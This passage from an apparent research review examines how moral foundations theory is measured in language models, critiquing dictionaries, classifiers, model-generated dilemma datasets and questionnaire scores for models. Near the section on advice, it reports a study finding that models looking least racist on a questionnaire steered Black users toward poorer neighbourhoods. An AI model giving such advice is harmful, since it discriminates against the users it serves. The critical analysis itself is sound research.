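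Nguyen and colleagues found little overlap between the three dictionaries. The first two share only 281 words, and about 90% of the words in the extended dictionary are in neither of the others. Oddly, the extended dictionary's strongest care words include "pocket" and "drivers". The second edition lists "father" under authority and "mother" under care, so mentioning someone's father can raise a post's authority score. In one 140-word post about a sister's drug addiction, the only match for authority was the word "refuses".

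The choice of instrument can change a study's findings. Nguyen and colleagues analyzed posts about family and marriage from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The second dictionary made every foundation except fairness look prominent, but with their own classifier only loyalty was prominent.

Dictionaries can also produce training data on a large scale. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes 230,000 argumentative texts, balanced across the five foundations, whose labels came from a lexicon that links foundations to Wikipedia concepts. Researchers used them for the Moral Debater, a 2022 system that generates arguments appealing to chosen foundations. A model trained on such labels largely learns to reproduce the lexicon. The even balance is also artificial, since sanctity is much rarer than care in the human-labelled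 collections.

### What a classifier learns

Nguyen and colleagues trained their classifier, Mformer, on human labels. They combined the Twitter, Reddit and news collections, 87,135 texts in all, and held back a tenth for testing. They fine-tuned a small language model, RoBERTa, five times, once per foundation. Each version scores a text between 0 and 1. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen text with the label above a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Mformer's AUC was between 0.83 and 0.85 for every foundation, while the dictionaries' was between 0.54 and 0.69.

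The model also worked on texts unlike its training texts. On the vignettes it reached 0.95 for authority, but only 0.75 for loyalty. It tended to label loyalty scenes as authority, including one in which a head cheerleader boos her own school's team.

Mformer has learned which wordings make it likely that at least one trained annotator would assign a given label. This is often useful, but high accuracy shows that annotators applied the categories predictably, not that moral concerns naturally divide that way. Testing Mformer on the vignettes has the same problem, because psychologists used the same theory to write and sort them.

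The results also depend on how researchers combine the labels. When Skórski and Landowska used the any-annotator rule on the Reddit corpus, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 missed 69.5% of the sanctity comments. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, the same model missed 7.9% on the same corpus. The two studies defined a correct answer differently, and their prompts may also have differed. *Beyond Human Judgment* used a statistical model to estimate how reliable each annotator was and give more weight to the reliable ones. It also counted Claude as an extra annotator, so Claude's own answers affected which answers counted as correct.

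A newer classifier, described in *Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026), uses scores from a dictionary for a rival taxonomy, Morality as Cooperation. This theory sorts moral concerns into seven kinds of cooperation, such as helping family and returning favours. Without the dictionary scores, the classifier's F1 on the vignettes fell from .67 to .50, so the rival categories help to predict MFT's labels. But the experiment can't show which taxonomy is better, because only MFT's labels counted as correct. Fu and Rizoiu also left out liberty because the datasets label it inconsistently, although whether liberty is a foundation is still an open question in the theory.

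The existence of labelled data also influences which theory researchers use. *What Does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality* (2023) reports choosing MFT over Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values because the Twitter corpus was available.

### Could the annotators have said no?

A defender of these datasets can point out that annotators were free to find no foundation in a text. In the hate-speech part of the Twitter corpus, the majority label was "nonmoral" for about 90% of the tweets. The defender can also argue that if the categories meant nothing, annotators would have applied them haphazardly and Mformer could not have predicted their labels on new texts.

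This is a good reply to the charge that the labels are arbitrary, but a weaker one to the charge that they are imposed, because "nonmoral" is a judgment about the tweet and not about the list of foundations. The five-way division also seems harder to learn than the line between moral and nonmoral. Hoover and colleagues' neural network reached an F1 of .80 for recognising moral tweets, but between .41 and .70 for individual foundations. They suspect that this was because each foundation had fewer examples, which may well be the explanation. A more direct test could be to collect the comments in the Reddit corpus that annotators marked as thin morality and see whether many of them share a concern, such as honesty, that the list leaves out.

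Brendan Kennedy and colleagues' 2021 study *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language* compared people's writing with their own MFQ scores instead of using annotators. It found that moral concerns show in people's language, some more clearly than others. Annotators' training can't have created that link. The result supports the modest claim that the categories are useful, but the categories still came from the MFQ. A link between sanctity scores and language, for instance, could arise simply because religious people score higher on sanctity and write more about church.

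## What happens when models write and label the moral data?

People who label tweets start with existing text, whereas a language model that writes the data usually starts with a category named in its prompt. Later checks could still expose a bad label or a list of foundations that doesn't suit the material, but in most of these datasets the checks mainly test whether the model followed its instructions.

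### Six actions for every dilemma

In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write MFD-LLM, a set of moral dilemmas for testing language models. They first asked GPT-4o to explain MFT's concepts and match actions to foundations, and judged that it could. They then drew up 14 rules with help from moral psychologists. Each dilemma had to be realistic and come with six possible actions, one per foundation (including liberty). The actions had to be equally convincing and represent their foundations "very precisely and rigorously", without using words that would reveal the foundation.

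In the paper's example, a manager at a software company discovers a security flaw that could expose users' personal data. The care option is to warn the users at once and help them. The fairness option is to publish a report and plan compensation, and the loyalty option is to work with the team to fix the flaw internally first. The authority option is to follow directions from higher management, and the liberty option is to give users tools to protect themselves. The sanctity option is to stop all other projects to concentrate on "cleansing the software". A thorough security review is a sensible response, but apart from the word "cleansing" it has little to do with purity. GPT-4o had to write a sanctity option because the format required one, whether or not the situation raised a concern about purity.

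GPT-4o wrote over 2,500 dilemmas and graded them on 20 questions. Six questions ask whether each option precisely represents its foundation. Others ask whether the scenario is realistic, or whether an option makes its foundation too obvious. Jotautaitė and colleagues kept the 1,079 dilemmas with the best grades and the best balance between foundations. One author then graded 10% of the dilemmas by hand and agreed with GPT-4o in over 92% of cases.

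That agreement shows GPT-4o applied the rules much as their author would. But both graders knew which foundation each option was supposed to express. People who had never heard of MFT might describe the options differently, and probably few would say the software review was about sanctity.

The format also means that no choice can count against the list of foundations. If a model warns the users because hiding the flaw would be dishonest, its answer still adds one to the score for care. Claude 2 failed to choose in 24% of the dilemmas, but the results table puts those cases under "Neither", and they are evidence about Claude 2, not about the list. The scores show how a model divides its choices among six foundations, and they would look just as orderly if human morality had four foundations or nine.

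### What the models chose

Jotautaitė and colleagues tested nine models. With all six options available, the models mostly chose care and fairness and rarely chose sanctity or loyalty, though Llama-3-70b chose authority most often. The researchers also offered the options in pairs, in threes and one at a time, when the model only had to say whether it would take the action. GPT-4o's answers changed a great deal between formats:

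| Foundation | Accepted when offered alone | Chosen from all six |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 91% | 29% |
| Sanctity | 83% | 7% |
| Liberty | 77% | 18% |
| Authority | 76% | 9% |
| Fairness | 68% | 33% |
| Loyalty | 44% | 4% |

Jotautaitė and colleagues treat such differences as inconsistency, but the figures for sanctity aren't necessarily inconsistent. Someone could be willing to review all the software and still think warning the users matters more.

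In the researchers' tables, GPT-4o chose loyalty 13% of the time when the only alternative was care, but 25% of the time when a sanctity option was added. Stable preferences can't produce this increase, because anyone who prefers loyalty to both care and sanctity must also prefer it to care alone. GPT-3.5, Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 show a similar jump. Answers to the three-option questions are generally closer to an even split, so some of them may be little better than random. Either way, the researchers are right that these preferences are not robust.

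The low scores for sanctity and loyalty may also partly reflect the quality of the options. Jotautaitė and colleagues found it hard to get equally compelling options for every foundation, and report that the final dataset represents care in 1,068 dilemmas, but loyalty in only 821 and sanctity in 803. Since every dilemma has six options, these figures presumably count the options that represented their foundation well enough. If so, about a quarter of the sanctity options were weak examples even by GPT-4o's grading. A model might reject "cleansing the software" because it is an odd first response to a data leak, rather than because the model gives sanctity little weight.

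### Does the test favour the model that wrote it?

GPT-4o was also the most consistent model across the different formats, followed by the other GPT models. This may be because GPT-4o had written the options and judged them equally convincing. Jotautaitė and colleagues cite research showing that models favour their own writing, and they list the reliance on a single model for writing and grading as a limitation. But GPT-4o might have been just as consistent on dilemmas written by Claude or by people. The study can't separate these explanations because it used only one writer.

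*MM-MoralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) built its picture-based test twice, using a different model to write the scenarios each time. First, GPT-4o rewrote 116 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes ten times each, keeping the events but changing the characters and places. An image generator drew the scenes, speech bubbles supplied the dialogue, and three people voted on the best versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro then replaced GPT-4o for the second test. Ten models' scores on the two tests correlated at .992, and GPT-5 came first on both.

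GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro shrank from 6.1 points to 3.5 when Gemini did the writing. Gemini may have benefited slightly from being tested on its own writing, but InternVL3-38B, which comes from neither company, lost more points than either model. So the choice of writer seems to matter little for this test. It could matter more for MFD-LLM, where GPT-4o invented the situations as well as the details. Both versions of the picture test used the same foundations and the same human-written events, so their agreement isn't evidence that the foundations are the right categories.

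In one of Yan and colleagues' tasks, the model has to choose which foundation a scene violates. It can also answer "not morally wrong", but that always counts as a mistake because every scene comes from a vignette that depicts a violation. A model that gave this answer for the coach vignette would lose a point, even though some of the people who rated that vignette saw nothing wrong in what the coach did.

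### Labels passed from model to model

Models can also label material that already exists. In *MoralCLIP*, Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025) started with CLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into points in a shared space, so that a photo of a dog lands near the words "a photo of a dog". They wanted pictures and captions that expressed the same moral foundations to land close together, even if they showed different things.

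Condez and colleagues took their human data from the Socio-Moral Image Database, for which 2,716 people had rated 2,941 images. To turn the ratings into labels, they counted an image as relevant to a foundation if its relevance score was above 2.84 and irrelevant if it was below 2.15, and ignored scores in between. They also set cut-offs for how morally good or bad an image seemed. After they removed the images that were unclear on all five foundations, 2,401 remained.

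This procedure assumes that a morally good image shows a virtue under every foundation relevant to it, and a bad one shows a vice. No image can therefore show an act that is kind but disloyal. A picture of someone lying to a boss to protect a brother would have to show only virtues, show only vices, or be left out.

The researchers trained a classifier on the 2,401 images and used it to label pictures from two large collections, ImageNet and LAION. The final training set had 15,000 images, of which 10,602 came from ImageNet and 1,997 from LAION, so the classifier labeled 84% of them. Another model wrote the captions. Each caption inherited its picture's labels, so nobody judged whether the words themselves expressed care or loyalty.

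Training then combined CLIP's usual objective with a moral one. The moral objective gives each picture and caption a target similarity, which is twice the proportion of their combined labels that both have, minus one. Suppose a picture has the labels care and loyalty, and a caption has only care. They share one label out of two, so the target is 2 × ½ − 1 = 0. The target is 1 if their labels are identical and −1 if they have none in common. The objective therefore directly rewards a space organised by foundation.

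Condez and colleagues tested the training by using images to search for similar ones, counting a result as correct if it shared at least one label with the search image. On a standard measure of search quality, the score rose from 42 out of 100 for ordinary CLIP to 72 after training. For captions, it rose from 39 to 62. The test images came from the human-rated database, so their labels came from applying the cut-offs to people's ratings. The captions' labels were still taken from the pictures.

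In a control experiment, the researchers trained CLIP on the same pictures and captions without the labels, and it scored only 43 on the image search. They conclude that moral understanding "requires explicit guidance". The result also suggests that the organisation by foundation came from the labels, since training on thousands of morally charged pictures without them barely produced it.

The classifier behind most of those labels had looked accurate on held-out images from the filtered database, with an average F1 of .80. Condez and colleagues then asked students to label 200 images from the enlarged dataset. Agreement between the classifier and the students' majority label, measured by kappa, was .45 for care, .34 for loyalty, .23 for fairness, .22 for sanctity and .02 for authority, the last hardly better than chance. The students often disagreed with each other too, so classifier error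 doesn't explain all of the mismatch. But for authority, at least, the result doesn't support the researchers' claim that the classifier "captures genuine moral patterns".

### Leaving the list out of the prompt

A researcher can also have the model name the moral concerns before applying a theory. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) gave GPT-4 everyday actions from Reddit, selecting ones on which people were likely to disagree. One was eating food that you don't like, which GPT-4 turned into a dinner where a friend has worked hard on the dish. GPT-4 described how eating or refusing the dish might go badly, listed the people affected, and named the values at stake for each of them, including respect for others' effort, self-sacrifice and honesty.

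Chiu and colleagues mapped the values onto theories only afterwards, and they used five: MFT, the World Values Survey, Maslow's hierarchy of needs, Aristotle's virtues and Plutchik's wheel of emotions. Using several theories makes it easier to see what any one of them leaves out. Truthfulness was by far the most common of Aristotle's virtues in the data, at over 50%, but MFT has no foundation for it. A dataset built only around MFT would have to omit truthfulness or put it under another heading, as the Twitter coding guide does with honesty, which it puts under fairness. Among MFT's foundations, fairness was the most common and purity the least common, which Chiu and colleagues interpret as a bias of GPT-4.

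The method isn't free of theory, though. GPT-4's training data surely included descriptions of all five schemes, and Chiu and colleagues chose them partly because their values are common in the text that models learn from. The researchers generated over 50,000 dilemmas and dropped every value that appeared in fewer than 100 of them, which left 301 values. They then took 80 dilemmas from each of 17 topics, for a total of 1,360.

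To check whether the dilemmas resembled real ones, they compared each of 30 Reddit posts with the three most similar dilemmas and judged about half of the matches to be similar. This is modest support, because they looked only at the closest matches. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) avoids the problem by starting with real dilemmas. It prompts a model to name the main value behind each option in one to four words, with no list to choose from.

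Researchers who need data for every foundation can easily build the list of foundations back into the data. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) set out to assess models' advice on dilemmas about all five foundations, but DailyDilemmas had too few about authority and purity. The researchers therefore looked for Reddit posts that resembled the MFQ's items on those two foundations and had GPT-4o rewrite the posts as dilemmas. If a model's advice on those dilemmas matches its MFQ answers, that may be partly because the researchers used the questionnaire to find the posts.

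### How clear cases crowd out mixed ones

Prompts, filters and balancing tend to favour textbook examples. A model given a definition and an example of loyalty is likely to write something that resembles both. A grader then checks whether the result precisely represents loyalty. The comment about the friend who lied to protect her brother would do poorly, because it isn't only about loyalty. A story about a soldier who refuses to betray the rest of the unit would be more likely to pass. Human reviewers can have the same effect. The experts who reviewed GPT-5-mini's vignettes for Yu and colleagues checked that each one kept to its intended foundation.

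Such filtering also happens outside MFT. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses MoralChoice, a set of dilemmas based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's moral rules. The researchers kept only the dilemmas in which annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions broke the intended rule. This made the experiment easier to interpret, but it removed the cases where both actions, or neither, seemed to break the rule.

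Balancing a dataset changes how common each category appears to be. Sanctity is rare in the human-labelled collections, but *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses exactly 100 images per foundation from MM-MoralBench. Equal groups make scores easier to compare. They also make sanctity appear as common as care, and someone who saw only the dataset couldn't tell that the researchers had chosen the equal numbers.

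Two of the newest datasets were built in the same way. For *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 expand hand-written examples into 1,200 pairs, each with one moral and one neutral sentence. Software checked the pairs for length, similarity and telltale words, and a model judged the quality of the neutral sentences. Claude also wrote 300 dilemmas, 20 for each possible pair of foundations.

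A companion paper, *Output Dilution* (2026), prints two of the sentence pairs, and in both the neutral sentence may not be neutral. In the care pair, people offer shelter to someone stranded in a storm, while in the neutral version they offer directions to someone lost in a new city, which is also kind. In the fairness pair, a manager promotes the most qualified candidate despite personal ties, while in the neutral version the manager promotes whoever applied first, which many employees would consider unfair. A model that learns to separate such pairs may be learning which sentence is the more typical example of care or fairness rather than which one involves it.

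*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a much larger set, with over 84,000 generated samples. To validate the pictures, the researchers had Gemini write captions for them and found that the words in the captions clustered by foundation. Because the researchers had used the foundations to specify the pictures, this clustering is good evidence that the image generator drew what they asked for, but no evidence that the foundations are natural categories.

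The same method works for other schemes. *CounterMoral* (2026) used GPT-4 to generate 30 actions based on each of several ethical frameworks. For deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, GPT-4's examples included telling the truth and keeping promises. Its ability to write such examples is weak evidence that deontology is correct, and its ability to write good examples of loyalty is equally weak evidence for MFT.

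### Why researchers use synthetic data anyway

The practical case for synthetic data is strong. Existing questionnaires and vignettes are short, and Jotautaitė and colleagues wanted more variety than these could provide. Generated examples can also fill categories that are rare in ordinary text. Chiu and colleagues point out that such examples reduce the need to use Reddit users' accounts of sensitive problems without the users' full knowledge.

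A model that encountered the MFQ in training could also repeat memorised answers. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* favours MoralChoice over the trolley problem for a similar reason. New wording prevents a model from recalling the items, but the model may still have learned the theory behind them, and MFD-LLM relied on GPT-4o having learned it. A model that has never seen the dilemma about the software flaw may still recognise its options as care, fairness and so on.

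Human reviewers can reduce the circularity if they are allowed to reject a category. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write moral scenarios and explain what each foundation would require in them. In one, a terminally ill patient wants a doctor's help to die, and GPT-4o's explanation for sanctity is that life is inherently valuable. Human judges rated how convincing each explanation was from 1 to 4, or marked it "N/A" if the foundation was irrelevant to the scenario. A judge with that option could have marked sanctity as irrelevant to the software flaw.

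Galatolo and colleagues also say that a moral assistant should not depend on one set of values, and that they used MFT only as an example. But they then trained a classifier on the judges' ratings to score other models automatically. It did badly at predicting which of the five answers the judges gave, so they settled for a version that only separates convincing explanations from the rest. That version no longer has a separate answer for a foundation that doesn't apply.

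## What do models' scores on moral foundations questionnaires measure?

A model's score on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire summarizes how it answered 30 questions under one prompt. There is only weak evidence that the score measures the model's moral outlook, though researchers often treat it that way. Small changes to the prompt alter many of the answers, and the scores poorly predict the advice a model gives.

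### How a model takes the questionnaire

An early study, *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) by Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues, used the MFQ to examine how prompts change the moral judgments that models express. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, describe a typical procedure. They put each of the 30 items in a separate prompt, so that no answer can influence the next. For one loyalty item, the model rates how relevant "whether or not someone showed a lack of loyalty" is to its thinking about right and wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). It has to start its response with the number, which software then reads. Costa and colleagues ask each question ten times and average the ratings. For some models, they can also see the probability of each digit. If a model gives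 70% to 4 and 30% to 3, its expected rating is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.7.

The loyalty score is the average of six items. Suppose a model gives 3 for whether someone showed love for their country, 4 for betraying a group and 4 for a lack of loyalty. It gives 1 for being proud of one's country's history, 2 for standing by relatives who have done wrong, and 1 for putting teamwork above self-expression. Its loyalty score is 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5. A model that alternated between 2 and 3 would get the same score, even though it wouldn't rate betrayal much higher than national pride.

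Some of the items make little sense for a language model. It has no country to be proud of, and it will never be a soldier who disagrees with a commanding officer, which is the situation described in one authority item. A model that strongly disagrees with the statement about national pride because it has no country gets the same score on that item as a person who strongly disagrees because they are ashamed of theirs.

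### Why there are always five scores

Averaging the answers by foundation produces five scores whatever pattern the answers have. If someone randomly split the 30 items into five groups of six and named the groups after colours, every model would still get a red score, a blue score and so on. The scores would differ because some statements are easier to agree with than others, and a chart of them would look like a profile. Averaging can't show that the items were badly grouped, though a factor analysis could.

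Fewer than five numbers may be enough to describe a model's profile. Across the 15 models that Costa and colleagues tested, the average scores were 4.41 for fairness, 4.11 for care, 2.55 for authority, 2.53 for loyalty and 1.95 for sanctity. A model that only preferred liberal-sounding statements would get a similar profile. In the published scores, loyalty and authority also have a correlation of about .88, so a model's authority score adds little information beyond its loyalty score. This figure is rough because there are few models and many are closely related.

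An odd profile may also result from refusals to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored exactly 2.00 on care, loyalty and authority, and higher on sanctity than on care. It seems unlikely that the model gives more moral weight to chastity than to cruelty. It may have declined to rate many items, since some models in the study refused to give ratings even after repeated attempts.

Some researchers use the categories without relying on the theory. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, generated 1,000 test cases from the foundations. They acknowledge that MFT is contested and write that a better taxonomy could replace it without changing how their evaluation works. Using the foundations this way is a sensible method of getting varied test cases, but its success is no evidence for MFT, since another list would have served as well.

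### Differences between models, characters and countries

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) used the Vignettes instead of the MFQ. Twenty-one models rated how wrong the behaviour was in 116 scenes, and Kirgis compared their ratings with those of a sample of Americans. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The biggest gap was for loyalty. For almost every company, larger and newer models were further from the human ratings.

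Kirgis suggests that the loyalty scenes may often set loyalty against honesty, which companies train their models to value. If so, a low loyalty score partly measures honesty, which has no separate score.

Kirgis also checked whether the models' scores correlated as MFT predicts. Loyalty, authority and sanctity did correlate with one another. Care and fairness, which the theory groups as individualizing foundations, did not correlate strongly, while care correlated strongly with both authority and sanctity. Kirgis thinks this is because every company tries to prevent toxic output. The paper reasonably concludes that MFT is useful for describing differences between models, but the correlations are mixed evidence that the models' judgments are organised as the theory describes.

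A model's scores also depend on the character it is told to play, and changing the character can move a score more than changing the model. Costa and colleagues had each model answer as 100 different characters. One character averaged 4.40 on sanctity across the models, and another averaged 1.02. Without a character, the models' sanctity scores ranged from 0.83 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 3.52 for GPT-4.1 Nano.

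Costa and colleagues call a model morally robust if it gives the same rating each time it plays the same character. The Claude models were by far the most robust, with ratings that typically varied by about 0.01 points, compared with about 0.3 for Grok 4. The term "moral robustness" overstates what this measures, because a model can score highly by playing 100 characters with incompatible moral views, as long as it plays each of them consistently. The researchers also used a setting that keeps randomness low, and the OpenAI models they tested at other settings became less consistent as randomness increased.

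In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) asked six open-weight models to answer the MFQ-2 as people from 19 countries, with 50 runs per country. The paper wrongly lists liberty as one of the six scales, but its appendix prints the correct items and scoring, so the mistake seems to affect only the description.

A more serious problem is that some of the published results are impossible. Answers on the MFQ-2 run from 1 to 5, so the average gap between a model's answers and those of a country's people can't be more than 4. Seven of the 114 published gaps exceed 4, and the largest is 4.79. This makes it hard to trust the ranking of models and countries based on these gaps.

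Münker concludes that models flatten cultural differences. A separate test checked whether each model's answers changed with the country it was asked to represent. Mistral 7B's answers changed detectably on only two of the 36 items, which supports Münker's conclusion for that model. But Qwen 2.5 7B's answers changed on 34 items, and those of the larger Qwen and Mistral models changed on 33 and 32. These changes may still be inaccurate, since a model can give different answers for Japan and Peru and be wrong about both. When a model answers as someone from Japan, its answers reflect how it represents Japanese people, which isn't the same as having moral views of its own.

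### Have the models seen the test before?

Models may have learned the MFQ's items, or the scores that psychologists expect, during training. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models for this contamination on four questionnaires. They asked the models to write out each item given only its number, and measured how similar each answer was to the real item. The models also had to fill in a missing keyword and match each item to the category it measures.

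| Questionnaire | Similarity to real wording | Baseline similarity | Keywords recovered | Matching items to categories (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five personality | 0.36 | 0.32 | 34% | 0.96 |
| Schwartz's values | 0.37 | 0.41 | 57% | 0.91 |
| MFQ | 0.17 | 0.30 | 35% | 0.95 |
| Dark personality traits | 0.24 | 0.19 | 31% | 0.93 |

Across all four questionnaires, the models' attempts to recall an item were, on average, no closer to it than a short definition of its category. The attempts had an average similarity to the item of 0.31, compared with a baseline of 0.32 for the definition. The models did worst on the MFQ, but they recovered its keywords about as often as those of the Big Five, so the MFQ isn't less contaminated on every measure.

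The low figure for wording may also understate how much of the questionnaire the models have memorised, because a model could memorise the questions without their numbers. The numbering also varies between versions. Han and colleagues used a 32-item version that includes two attention checks, while other researchers leave those out or group the items by foundation. A model that had memorised a different version would get the numbers wrong.

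Averages also hide big differences between models. GPT-5 recovered 81% of the MFQ's keywords, and Qwen3-235B only 14%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 97% of the requests, so its near-perfect similarity to the MFQ (0.95) is based on about three answers.

The models did best at matching items to categories, with an average F1 of 0.94 across the questionnaires. Han and colleagues treat this as a sign that the models have memorised how the tests work, and compare the score with random guessing, which would score about 0.2 for five categories. Random guessing is too low a baseline, because eight of the 30 scored MFQ items contain the name of their foundation or a form of it, such as "lack of loyalty" or "respect for authority". Anyone who reads English could match those items without having seen the test.

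Other items are less obvious. Someone who had never heard of MFT might not put "Men and women each have different roles to play in society" under authority. If models match items like this one to foundations much more accurately than such people do, they have probably learned something about the theory or the test. Han and colleagues didn't compare the models with people, so their result doesn't show whether the models relied on that knowledge or only on the items' wording.

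The same doubt applies to their finding that models can produce a desired score on request. Given an MFQ item, its foundation and a target score, the models missed the target by an average of 0.68 points, compared with 2.17 for random choices. But the MFQ has no reverse-worded items, so getting a high score only requires choosing "strongly agree" or "extremely relevant". When asked what score each option earns, the models did worse on the MFQ than on the other questionnaires. This may be partly because the prompt described all scores as positive integers, while the MFQ's official scale starts at 0.

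### Do the answers stay the same?

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jana Jung and colleagues gave 17 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) and two tests of prejudice, then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter much. When they ended the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon, the models gave the same MFQ rating 88% of the time on average. This fell to 63% when they reworded the items and to 58% when they reversed the order of the answer options. With the order reversed, consistency ranged from 40% for Llama 3.1 8B to 72% for Llama 3.1 70B.

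This measure is strict because it counts a change from 4 to 5 as much as a change from 0 to 5. People also change some of their answers when a question is reworded. After giving both versions to 144 Americans, Jung and colleagues judged the models' consistency on the reworded items acceptable. But earlier research found that reversing the order of the options has little effect on people. A model whose rating depends on which option comes first is partly responding to the layout of the question.

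The models' scores did correlate with their scores on other tests as one would expect from studies of people. Models with higher authority scores tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the attitude that women are pure and need men's protection. Models with higher fairness scores tended to score slightly lower on hostile sexism. Jung and colleagues count this as evidence that the tests measure what they should, but the evidence is fairly weak because all the tests ask models to rate opinions in much the same way. Training a model to reject offensive statements and endorse fair treatment could produce the link between fairness and hostile sexism without giving the model any stable moral concerns.

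### Do the scores match the advice?

A harder test is whether the scores predict what a model does. Jung and colleagues asked the models for advice on dilemmas. In one, Julia's boss has deliberately left her colleagues out of the plans for an event, and she wonders whether to tell them. Advising her to keep quiet counts as support for authority. For each foundation, a model's score on the dilemmas is the share in which its advice favours that foundation, as judged by GPT-4o. The researchers left out one of the 17 models because it didn't follow instructions well enough.

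| Foundation | Dilemmas | Average share favouring the foundation | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 37 | 56% | 44% to 64% |
| Fairness | 43 | 65% | 59% to 71% |
| Loyalty | 43 | 37% | 32% to 46% |
| Authority | 60 | 28% | 23% to 34% |
| Sanctity | 44 | 51% | 39% to 57% |

For every foundation, the correlation between models' advice on dilemmas and their scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) was either negative or weakly positive. This is especially surprising for authority and sanctity, because the researchers had used MFQ items to find the dilemmas for those two foundations, which should have made agreement between advice and scores more likely.

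The models gave such similar advice that even a good questionnaire would probably predict the differences between them badly, so the result is weaker evidence against the MFQ than it first appears. On authority, the highest and lowest models differ by about seven dilemmas out of 60. The tests of prejudice provide stronger evidence. In those tests, the models that looked least racist on the questionnaire tended to steer Black users most strongly towards poorer neighbourhoods.

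The advice may also be a poor measure of the foundations. In one sanctity dilemma, a family friend refuses to shower regularly, and advising the user to confront her counts as support for sanctity. Someone could give that advice out of kindness, or because they think friends should be honest. A mismatch between the questionnaire and the advice could therefore mean that either one measures the foundations poorly.

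Jung and colleagues suggest two reasons why the questionnaires might mislead. Blunt questions about sensitive subjects may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for practical help doesn't. People also rarely ask a model to rate something from 0 to 5, so its behaviour in that format may not carry over to ordinary conversation. Kirgis cites a 2024 study by José Luiz Nunes and colleagues that found significant inconsistencies between models' answers to two of MFT's own tests, the MFQ and the Vignettes.

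These doubts also apply to experiments that alter a model's internal activations and measure the effect with the MFQ-2, because a change in scores may not mean that the model will behave differently outside the questionnaire.

### One respondent or many?

Psychologists normally use factor analysis to check whether the MFQ's items group as intended. That requires a sample of respondents who differ from one another, and researchers disagree about what such a sample would be for language models. *Is Machine Psychology here?* (Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues, 2024) questions whether tests designed for people are safe to use on models at all, and calls for standards like those psychologists developed for human testing.

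Most researchers, including Jung and colleagues, treat each model as one respondent. Jung and colleagues' study therefore has 17 respondents, several of which are different sizes of the same model. The MFQ's original validation had tens of thousands of people. Because the study has fewer respondents than questions, a factor analysis would be close to meaningless, and they didn't attempt one.

Researchers could also treat a model as a population and each run as a separate person. Suhaib Abdurahman and colleagues warned in 2024 that a model's answers vary much less than those of a human sample. A more basic problem arises if researchers ask every item in a fresh conversation, because random variation in one answer is then unrelated to random variation in another. A run in which the model happens to rate betrayal 5 instead of 4 is no more likely to produce a high rating for lack of loyalty.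 The items will correlate only by chance, so factor analysis will have no real correlations to explain.

Researchers can create more meaningful variation by giving the model different characters to play. According to Jung and colleagues, Greg Serapio-García and colleagues did this with a personality test in 2023 and found high reliability and validity for 8 of 18 models. But the results may depend on which characters researchers choose. A set of devout conservatives and secular liberals would produce strong correlations among loyalty, authority and sanctity, while a set that differed mainly in occupation might not.

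The published factor analyses of models' answers cover personality questionnaires, not moral ones. In 2023, *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* reported that models' answers differ systematically from people's. Tom Sühr and colleagues later found, in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2025), that models' answers do not reproduce the five factors found in human answers. Also in 2025, Sanne Peereboom and colleagues found factors that looked arbitrary and did not match the human ones. These studies can't show that the MFQ would fail too. But the Big Five is one of the most thoroughly studied schemes in psychology, so it would be optimistic to expect the MFQ, which has a weaker record in people, to work better in models.

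Even if a model played hundreds of characters and its answers divided neatly into the five foundations, the result would be hard to interpret. When a model playing a churchgoing soldier rates loyalty, authority and sanctity highly, it could be drawing on thousands of soldiers' own words or on a summary of moral foundations theory.

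## Do separable directions inside a model show that the foundations are real?

Researchers have also looked for the foundations in models' internal activations, rather than in their questionnaire answers, and found a direction for each one. Pushing a model's activations along one of these directions usually changes its answers as expected. This is good evidence that models can tell some kinds of moral scene from others, but weak evidence that the foundations are basic parts of morality, because the same methods also find directions for verb tense and for Carl Jung's personality functions.

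### How to compute a direction

When a language model reads a sentence, each of its layers turns the text into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Yu and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of each vignette, at every layer. They then computed a foundation's direction by subtracting one average from another:

v = (a − b) / ‖a − b‖

Here a is the average activation for the foundation's scenes, and b is the average for a set of comparison scenes. Dividing by ‖a − b‖, the length of the difference, gives every direction a length of 1. The comparison scenes showed breaches of convention in most tests and came from another foundation in others.

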